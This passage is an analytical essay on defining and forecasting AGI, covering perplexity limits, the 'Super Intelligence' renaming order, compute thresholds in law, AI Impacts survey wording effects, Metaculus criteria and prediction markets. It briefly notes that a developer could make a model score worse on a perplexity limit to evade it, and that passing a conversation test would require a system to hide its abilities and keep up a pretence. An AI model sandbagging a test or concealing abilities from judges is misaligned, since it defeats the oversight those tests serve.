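Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better. If the model assigns every correct token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, the same as picking at random from ten equally likely tokens each time.

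Perplexity has advantages for comparing models because it needs no human graders and keeps improving after a model has got full marks on an exam. But every model would have to be tested on the same text, and that text would have to be kept secret, like the questions in any good benchmark.

Perplexity is much less suitable for a limit relative to people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even small language models. By this measure, machines had overtaken people before ChatGPT came out, when they could do very few people's jobs. Perplexity also doesn't change when a developer gives the same model better tools, more time to think or a thousand copies of itself to work with, though all of these make the system more capable.

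A limit also gives developers an incentive to score badly. A developer could make a model's probabilities more even, which would worsen its perplexity without changing its first choice of word. If someone appointed an inspector with access to the original model, the inspector could detect this change.

A better scale would use tasks that people also do and would extend well above the best human score. Chess ratings meet both conditions. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as many game points when they play each other, and ratings have no upper limit. There is no comparable contest for running a company or planning a cyberattack, and averaging many contests would raise the same questions about weights as Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100.

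OpenAI's first threshold would instead depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That may be the most sensible part of the proposal, because it concerns control directly. A very capable model that people can monitor might be safer than a weaker one that they can't. But this threshold needs its own test, since a perplexity score doesn't show whether any of a model's activity is hidden.

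Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is true so far, but a rule that a company may not proceed until an outsider approves its safeguards would be a real limit, even if the threshold later moved. OpenAI said that pausing its own training in September came "at a real competitive cost". It would also benefit from a rule that applied to everyone, because its rivals would then share that burden.

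### The White House renames AI

President Trump used the same word for AI in general. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the idea became policy within about a week. Trump told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, then held a poll on Truth Social, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

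The order's stated reason for the new name, Super Intelligence, is that current systems do much more than imitate human intelligence. But the order applies the name to everything that federal law already called AI, which is any machine-based system that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for goals that people set. That includes spam filters and websites that recommend films. Because the name covers every AI system, it gives no information about what a system can do.

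Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said on the day of the signing that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. A flattering name fits that policy, but it may backfire because for decades people have used "superintelligence" mostly to warn about machines that nobody can control.

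The executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) has little legal effect. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The lawyer Dickey writes in *AI by any other name?* that the practical difficulty is that companies must now manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in others. A supplier may find "SI" in an agency's guidance and "AI" in the contract and in state law.

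Agencies mix the terms too. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project as an effort on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) points out that the order set no date for the switch, so the department may not be disobeying it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

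The name causes more serious confusion when politicians want to restrict dangerous systems. In the week Giella described, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, such a ban would include spam filters. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". That is closer to ordinary usage, but someone would have to define the bar.

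The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had until 28 November to propose a legal definition. If the definition covers only the most capable systems, the government will have to choose a threshold for them, as developers have to for AGI. If it again covers all AI, Congress will need another word for the systems that worry it most.

### Laws that set a number

Some lawmakers use other terms, regulating "general-purpose", "frontier" or "foundation" models. They mostly use the number of calculations in a model's training to decide whether it counts as one. An early American example was President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which Trump revoked in January 2025.

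| Rule | Name for the models | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training |
| California's frontier AI law (2025) | Frontier models | More than 10²⁶, with extra duties if the developer's yearly revenue is above $500 million |
| Biden's order (2023, revoked) | Dual-use foundation models | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences |

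A developer can estimate the number of calculations needed to train a model before training starts, without deciding whether the model will be intelligent. For a typical language model, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) times the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations, just under the European threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters and the same amount of text would be well over it.

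The EU still uses the word "general" in its law, which defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks. That definition could reopen the argument about AGI. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines again rely mostly on a number. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video.

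These thresholds measure the computing used to train a model, not what it can do. If better methods let developers reach the same ability with half the computing each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ calculations in 2025 would need a quarter of that in 2027, and California's law would no longer cover it. The extra computing a model uses after training to work longer on a hard question doesn't count either. The EU has partly allowed for this by letting the Commission add a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, and letting a developer above the threshold argue that its model doesn't pose the risk. Both exceptions require someone to judge the model's ability, but the law specifies who.

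The Trump administration has itself tried a more direct approach. A June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. It required three departments to set up a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *White House Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). A model that is very good at breaking into computers can be dangerous even if it is bad at everything else, so a test of that one ability is more useful to a security agency than a judgment about whether the model is AGI. But outside researchers can't check whether a classified test measures what it is supposed to.

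## One survey of researchers, two definitions, two dates

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has given different definitions to random groups of AI researchers in its surveys and compared the dates they predict. The comparison shows how much a definition affects a forecast. In the 2023 survey, one group predicted an even chance that machines could do every human task by 2047, while a group asked about every human occupation predicted an even chance by 2116.

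### How the survey worked

In October 2023, AI Impacts sent a survey to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. It offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 15% of those it reached replied, or 2,778 people. The results were published in a journal as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

Respondents were randomly assigned questions about one of two milestones that resemble AGI. The first, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second, full automation of labor (FAOL), arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that unaided machines can do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers".

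Both questions excluded anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts once machines could do it, even if employers still hire people. These definitions are much harder to meet than Legg's minimal AGI, since machines have to do everything, including plumbing, better and more cheaply than human workers.

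Each person gave three estimates, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

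The 2023 dates come from 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap can't be due to optimists choosing one and pessimists the other. The low response rate may have shifted both dates, but it doesn't explain the gap. The gap is also large compared with differences between kinds of researcher. Those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, which is about a sixth of the difference the wording made.

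### Why the gap is puzzling

An occupation is made up of tasks. A nurse takes blood pressure, updates records, lifts patients and notices when one of them is getting worse. Deciding which of these to do next is also a task. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would therefore do the whole job, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI, or very soon after it. The FAOL question is whether machines could be built "to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people, where "the task" is itself an occupation.

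Other results in the survey are just as odd. The 2023 dates for automating surgeons and AI researchers were both later than the date for HLMI, although "every task" includes everything that surgeons and AI researchers do. The date for solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics, a single task, was also later than HLMI. A respondent could reply that such a problem may be beyond human workers too, but that wouldn't explain the date for surgeons, since humans already perform surgery.

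The group asked about HLMI and the group asked about FAOL can't both be right if they understood the questions as AI Impacts intended. That doesn't prove that any one researcher holds contradictory beliefs, because nobody answered both questions.

### What might explain it

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so people in the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters that would delay progress.

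The disasters could explain the whole gap only if researchers thought them very likely. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a re-analysis of the 2023 data, Adamczewski (2024) calculates that the original FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051. By then the HLMI curve is above 50%. If achieving HLMI also means achieving FAOL, the chance of FAOL by 2051 must be at least half the chance that science continues undisturbed. The chance of undisturbed science could then be no more than about 40%, so researchers would have to put the chance of a major disruption within 28 years at around 60%. Most of them probably didn't think about disruptions unless the question mentioned them.

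The second difference is what people read just before the question. The FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they were bound to have a hard case in mind. The late dates for surgeons and AI researchers suggest that thinking about one demanding job is enough to push a forecast back a long way. This wouldn't necessarily make 2116 the worse answer. FAOL can't arrive before the last job is automatable, so the list may have reminded people of something that the HLMI group overlooked.

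Respondents may also have understood the words differently. An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), suggested that they might include physical work in "occupations" but not in "tasks". The survey gives some evidence against this. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. They also gave a later date for automating the work of AI researchers, which is mostly done at a computer, than that of surgeons.

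The same version suggested that some respondents forecast when employers would replace workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. "Full automation of labor" sounds more like something that happens to an economy than "high-level machine intelligence" does. But this could explain the whole gap only if researchers expected employers to keep hiring people for about 70 years after machines could do the same work better and more cheaply.

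A more likely difference is that "task" suggests something short and well specified, like a benchmark item. A head teacher's tasks include drawing up a timetable and answering a parent's email. The job also includes realising that a good teacher is about to quit, which wouldn't appear on a list of tasks. If the HLMI group had only the listed kind of work in mind, its early date makes sense, and so do the later dates for surgeons and AI researchers. This explains the mathematics result less well, because an unsolved mathematical problem is very well specified.

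Another possibility is that many researchers had no settled view and reacted to the general impression the question gave. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), offers some support for this. It used an easier definition, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecast was 2060, while the same method of analysis gave 2058 for the harder HLMI definition in 2016. So the easier definition apparently made little difference, whereas replacing "task" with "occupation" moved the date by decades. The comparison is loose, though, because the surveys were three years apart. When Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the original HLMI question again, the forecast was 2076.

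The FAOL date has also been unstable. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in little more than a year, while the HLMI date moved by one year and then 13. The small size of the first two FAOL samples, about 100 and 200 people, accounts for some of this. Adamczewski found another reason in the 2023 answers. For 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents put the chance of FAOL near zero and another put it near 100%. When opinion is split this way, the average stays close to 50% for decades, and a small change in the size of either group moves the date a long way. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

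### An experiment that could separate the causes

AI Impacts changed several things at once, so its data can't show how much each change contributed. A better design would vary three things independently: whether the question uses "task" or "occupation", whether it includes the assumption that science continues undisturbed, and whether a list of specific jobs comes first. If the 2,488 people whose answers AI Impacts analysed in 2023 had been divided equally among the eight resulting versions, each would have had 311 respondents, more than the FAOL question had in 2022.

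If the list caused most of the gap, people who saw it would give late dates whichever word the question used. If the word caused it, people asked about an "occupation" would give late dates even without the list. Researchers could then tell some of the people asked about "tasks" that a whole occupation counts as a task. If the gap closed, people had been thinking of smaller tasks.

Some respondents should also get both questions and explain any difference between their answers. This would show whether the gap remains once people notice it. AI Impacts already does something similar when it prepares a survey, asking test respondents to talk aloud about what they think each question means, according to its *FAQ*.

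### Asking for a year or for a probability

The same surveys show a second wording effect, this time between two logically equivalent versions of a question. Half the respondents estimated the number of years until a given probability was reached ("How long until there is a 50% chance?"), and the other half estimated the probability within a given number of years ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). The table shows the median answers from 2023, before any curve fitting.

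| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a time expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years. Those asked to name a probability gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. The fitted curves also differ by a factor of two, at 17 and 34 years. Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in 2019, when people asked for years gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked for probabilities.

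The numbers in the question may influence the answers. Someone asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years may assume that 10 years is meant to be soon, give it a low probability and work upwards from there. Whatever the reason, a journalist who asks experts for the year in which AGI becomes more likely than not will probably get an earlier forecast than one who asks how likely AGI is by 2040.

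This effect is smaller than the effect of asking about tasks rather than occupations. The way of asking that gives later dates for HLMI puts an even chance at 40 years, and the way that gives earlier dates for FAOL puts it at 70, so even the narrowest comparison leaves a gap of 30 years.

### One range instead of two dates

Articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. AI Impacts' summary of the previous survey, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, also led with HLMI and acknowledged that its headline figure "biasedly" left out FAOL. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also leads with the HLMI dates, but warns that other wordings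 give substantially different results.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as one, weighting them equally, and reports a range. By this method, the median expert gives a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The chance reaches 50% in 2073, but Adamczewski advises against quoting that date alone. The experts also disagree widely, with the middle half giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

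So the same survey can be cited to say that researchers see a 50% chance by 2047 or a 20% chance by 2048. Most of the difference comes from including FAOL, and some comes from using the median of the individual curves instead of their average, a choice in which Adamczewski has very low confidence.

A range is better than a single year, but pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers is harder to justify, because nobody has shown that respondents think the two are the same event. If they don't, the pooled range isn't a forecast of either. Adamczewski argues that Grace and colleagues have no good reason to keep tasks and occupations apart, since they already pool answers from people who supplied years and people who supplied probabilities. But those two versions of the question are about the same event. Reporting 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL separately also shows readers how much the definition matters.

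### After 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its announcement of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" but doesn't give new dates for HLMI or FAOL.

The 2023 dates are too old to use as a current forecast. The respondents had seen ChatGPT but none of today's agents, and they thought AI was unlikely to solve a famous open problem in mathematics before 2047, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared more recent forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had again underestimated progress, though they did better than the general public. Both 2023 dates may therefore be too late. The gap between them is still good evidence of how wording affects the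 answers, because both groups answered in the same month and knew the same things about AI.

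## Forecasting questions, betting markets and lab leaders' dates

Forecasting websites and betting markets publish resolution criteria, the written conditions under which a question counts as settled. A forecast is strictly about those conditions, even when the question's title is about AGI. The conditions vary widely. One popular question requires a system to explore an old Atari game, another requires a robot that can assemble a model car, and some markets pay out if OpenAI merely announces that it has built AGI.

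### Metaculus's two checklists

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events, and it combines the answers into a community median. Two of its questions are a common source for AGI dates. Metaculus's co-founder Anthony Aguirre wrote the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, in January 2020. A single system has to do four things:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, which a now-defunct contest offered for the first chatbot that judges couldn't tell from a person
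- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play, seeing only the screen

A Winograd schema tests common sense through an ambiguous pronoun. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long", "it" means the ladder. If "long" becomes "short", "it" means the van. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so a reader needs to know something about ladders and vans to tell which one "it" means.

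The system must also be able, for example, to explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe its progress in the game. This rule prevents a developer from bundling four specialised programs and calling them one system.

The harder question, about "general AI", dates from August 2020, and Manifold's play-money copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses the same criteria. The system must hold a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, while judges ask difficult questions meant to expose it as a machine. It must control a robot that can assemble a detailed 1:8-scale model Ferrari from the instructions. It must also average 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each, and score 90% on a set of programming problems like those used in job interviews.

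The two lists also use different human standards. A typical college-educated person should find everything on the first list easy. The second requires only that "at least some humans" can do each task, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* points out.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "general AI" |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Early 2025 | – | April 2030 |
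| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Late 2026 | – | April 2030 |

The latest median forecast for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* is 15 April 2030. That is only 11 days later than the median in early 2025, although the forecast moved out to 2033 in between. The range is wide, and in July 2026 Metaculus put half the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

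Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the easier question moved eight months later, even though models were improving quickly. General progress in AI can't explain a later date, but the details of the question's checklist might.

### Why the slowest item can set the date

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four easier conditions as met, leaving only the Atari game. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT.

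Mollick's count combines three models, while the question requires one system. This may matter little, since a current model should manage the schemas and the mathematics easily. The limit of ten SAT exams in training is a bigger obstacle. A model trained on much of the public internet has probably been trained on far more than ten, and developers rarely publish the data needed to check. A model that can prove new theorems might therefore fail the SAT condition because of its training data.

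Montezuma's Revenge is difficult for programs that learn by trial and error, because the player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes a test of Operator, an early OpenAI agent that looked at a screen and used a mouse and keyboard. The tester concluded that Operator met the original intention of the condition but struggled with the exact challenge. The newest models have full scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also consists of unfamiliar games, so they might well pass if someone ran the test properly. But no company needs its best model to play a 1984 game, and the question can't resolve until someone demonstrates a pass.

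Some bettors noticed this problem early. When a Manifold user set up the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, Metaculus's median date for the weak question was 18 October 2025. One person bet against weak AGI arriving by the end of the year because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements. The Metaculus question was still open after October 2025.

A checklist is complete only when its last item is. If T₁ to T₄ are the dates when a system first meets each condition while still meeting the others it has already passed, the date for the whole list is

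$$T=\max(T_1,T_2,T_3,T_4)$$

Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of being true by the end of 2030. If the four are independent, the chance that all are true is

$$0.8^4\approx 0.41$$

If they are fully linked, so that achieving one means achieving them all, the chance is 80%. The real figure is probably in between. Better AI models help with every item, but the model car also depends on robot hands, and the Atari game depends on someone running the test.

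If a list has four independent and equally likely items, each must be about 84% likely for the chance of meeting all four to reach 50%. The median date for the whole list is therefore later than the median date for any one item. If three items are 99% likely and the fourth is 50% likely, the chance of meeting all four is about 49%, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the fourth. For example, if someone expects language models to do everything else on the "general AI" list soon, their forecast depends mostly on when they expect a robot to build a model Ferrari.

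AI could also take longer to pass the conversation test than expected. Companies train chatbots to admit that they are AI, and a judge could catch one by asking it to multiply two nine-digit numbers, which it might do too quickly for a human. To pass, a system would have to hide some of its abilities and keep up the pretence for two hours. Somebody would have to want to build such a system, or at least instruct one to behave that way, and pay for the test.

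### Answering the title instead of the criteria

Some forecasters complain that people who answer these questions are thinking about AGI in general and haven't considered the listed conditions closely. If so, the median is a forecast about AGI in general rather than about those conditions.

The SAT rule gives some support for this. Anyone who applied it strictly would have to see a good chance that no leading model will ever qualify, yet in July 2026 the median forecast was that the whole list would be met in little more than a year. But forecasters may expect Metaculus to apply the rule leniently, as Mollick did.

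A third Metaculus question is about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive. The median in July was 28.1 months. Adding this to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. But general AI, as that question defines it, must be able to assemble a model car, and a machine that exceeded people at practically everything should be able to do that too. Medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,800 for weak AGI. Still, the order makes more sense if many forecasters had a loose idea of "AGI" in mind for at least one of the questions.

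The criteria may be too easy as well as too fussy. All the tasks are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to run a three-month project. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the market's creator would not want to call the first system that passes the harder list "AGI". Only seven people had traded, so the estimate reflects few opinions, but the worry is reasonable.

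Anyone quoting a Metaculus date should therefore mention the question's list of criteria. The date doesn't show when a machine could replace an accountant, but it is still useful, particularly to readers interested in robots.

### Markets on what OpenAI will announce

Polymarket and Kalshi, the two largest prediction markets, take bets on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, so nobody has to test a machine to settle them. A contract pays $1 if OpenAI makes the announcement, so a price of 12 cents corresponds to roughly a 12% chance.

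| Market | What counts as yes | Price before September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI by the end of 2026 | 12% in June |
| Kalshi | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI by the stated deadline | In April, 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030 |

The Polymarket figure comes from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), and the Kalshi prices come from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. An earlier article in The Information gave a similar range of 11% to 15% for an announcement in the following year.

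These prices depend on whether OpenAI will announce AGI as well as on whether it can build it. The company might build AGI without announcing it, or announce it when most researchers disagree. Until April 2026, its contract with Microsoft gave it financial reasons to care about the timing of an announcement, and traders had to guess at those reasons too.

The market *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* had drawn only 504 traders and $78,000 in trades by June. By comparison, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model in a single week. In a market as small as the AGI one, someone with a few thousand dollars could move the price, and well-informed traders have little to gain from correcting it.

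Greg Brockman's remarks at the September briefing were hard to judge under the written rules because he gave only a personal opinion that AGI had arrived. Asked whether Astra could mark its arrival, he said "it might be about this model", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Kalshi's rule requires an announcement by OpenAI, verified from OpenAI itself. The company didn't claim in its launch post to have built AGI, so "no" was the natural reading of September's events. Polymarket's looser rule accepts a statement by an "official representative", such as OpenAI's president, and allows "a consensus of credible reporting" as evidence, which might include the reports that attributed Brockman's view to the company. A trader could therefore argue for "yes", but "no" is still the better answer because a personal opinion is not a company announcement.

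ClearMarket had identified the weakness three months earlier, when it gave the Polymarket question a C for clarity because the rules named more than one kind of source and didn't specify which would take precedence if they disagreed. Polymarket settles such questions through a system called UMA, in which a proposed answer stands unless someone disputes it, and holders of UMA's crypto tokens vote on disputes. In a close case, a trader is therefore betting partly on how those token holders will interpret the rules.

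All these prices predate Astra's release, so they don't show how traders reacted to Brockman. The Polymarket question covers statements up to 31 December 2026, and Kalshi's longest deadline is the end of 2029. An earlier Metaculus question on whether OpenAI would claim GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it resolved as no.

Traders have also bet on a label. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compares two Kalshi markets on the day before OpenAI released Astra. One was on whether OpenAI would release Astra by October, and it traded at 98 to 99 cents. The other was on whether OpenAI would release a model called GPT-6 or higher by then, and it traded at 87 to 89 cents. The difference of about ten cents was almost entirely due to uncertainty about what OpenAI would call the model, which it named "GPT-6 Astra".

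### Letting people decide whether AGI exists

A question can also leave the decision to somebody outside the companies. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters, including 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in earlier tournaments. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, gives these medians:

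| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom is a sensible choice, since he has thought about advanced AI for decades and doesn't sell it. But forecasters have to predict his standards as well as the technology. If he decided that AGI must have a robot body, the date would be years later even if AI progressed at the same rate. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so the figure for that year makes more sense as an estimate of whether a reasonable judge like him would call something AGI by then than as a forecast of what he himself will say. The AI experts' row is also based on only five people.

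The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked whether more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. It gave them a definition, which reduces the effect of any one panellist's personal view of what counts as AGI. Under that definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

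Some details of this definition would delay the date. "Commercially available" excludes models that the leading labs have not released. Under "every", a system could do the work of lawyers, accountants and programmers and still fail because of one other occupation, much as one unmet item can delay a Metaculus checklist. The cost limit is generous, though. If a translator costs $40 an hour, the machine could cost up to $200 for the same work.

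The definition also solves a problem with OpenAI's charter, in which the comparison changes as machines take over work. The institute compares AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so a lawyer who becomes twice as good with AI doesn't raise the standard.

The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming that AGI comes this century. Because of that assumption, the dates make AGI seem more likely by then than the forecasters think it is. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2100 and, if it comes by then, an even chance that it comes by 2050. The overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%.

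### Recent forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Leaders of AI labs usually give a date in an interview and say much less about what would count. In November 2026 Legg gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Ilya Sutskever's estimate in The Information's article is for an AI that can learn as well as a person.

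| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weaker list | July 2026 | One system that passes four short tests, including an Atari game | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus, harder list | Late 2026 | One system that passes harder tests and builds a model car | Median April 2030 |
| Legg | November 2026 | A machine that does the cognitive tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
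| Hassabis | October 2026 | A machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Sutskever | Late 2025 | An AI that learns new knowledge as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | A system that beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if this century |

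The table mixes medians, probabilities and ranges, so even the last column isn't strictly comparable. Legg gives a 35% chance that minimal AGI will *not* arrive before 2028, which a headline about his date could easily leave out. Hassabis gave no probability. He may have meant that AGI is more likely than not within three years, or that it is nearly certain, which would be a much stronger forecast.

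Legg and the expert panel could agree about how quickly AI will improve. Someone could expect a machine to match typical people at ordinary mental tasks by 2027, but to need decades more to beat the best tenth of professionals in every office occupation. Those forecasts are consistent, though they imply slow progress between the two levels.

Hassabis's disagreement with the panel is harder to explain by differing definitions. His date is about twenty years earlier, even though his standard is at least as high. He wants a machine that could make discoveries like Einstein's, which hardly any professional at the 90th percentile could do. The rules on price and commercial availability might account for a few of those years, but most of the gap must come from different expectations about progress.

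### Separating words from expectations

Asking the same people about more than one definition helps show how much the definition matters. After the 2022 tournament, the institute asked participants how likely "AGI" and "transformative AI" were by 2070. For "AGI", cheap AI had to be able to replace human labour completely, or cause a comparably profound change. For "transformative AI", world economic output had to exceed its previous yearly record by at least 15%.

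| Group | AGI by 2070 | Transformative AI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| 78 superforecasters | 13% | 3.8% |
| 59 experts (58 for transformative AI) | 25% | 16% |

The two figures in each row come from nearly the same people, so they differ mostly because of the definition. The superforecasters thought AGI more than three times as likely as transformative AI. Within a column the definition is the same, so the figures differ mostly because the two groups expected different things to happen. The experts' probability was about twice the superforecasters' for AGI and about four times theirs for transformative AI.

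These answers are compatible, unlike the answers 69 years apart in the AI Impacts survey. Machines might be able to replace workers long before the economy grew by 15% in a year, because companies would still need to build data centres and robots, and governments might restrict their use.

Superforecasters who answered both the Bostrom question and the later survey gave a median 21% chance that Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. The survey's median for AGI was 13%, even by 2070. The simplest explanation is that they expected Bostrom to use the word for something short of replacing all human labour. The comparison is rough, since only about 30 of the 78 answered the Bostrom question, and only the tournament rewarded accuracy.

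The 2026 panel similarly distinguished AGI from a large effect on the world. It used Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. Many of them apparently think AI could change the world that much before it beats top professionals in every office occupation.

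Metaculus forecasters don't expect AGI to transform the economy immediately. Their median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4%, though only 35 people answered. That is more than twice the recent rate but below the 10% Satya Nadella set as his test for AGI, so his test would still be unmet five years after Metaculus had recorded AGI's arrival.

When forecasters accept the same definition and still disagree, they usually disagree about how fast AI will progress. The 2022 tournament included a checklist almost the same as Metaculus's harder one, with Montezuma's Revenge in place of the model car. The median superforecaster expected a system to meet it in 2060, and the median expert in 2046. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave 2040 for their own list, which also required a robot. The superforecasters' list was probably easier, but their date was 20 years later,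 so they must have expected slower progress.

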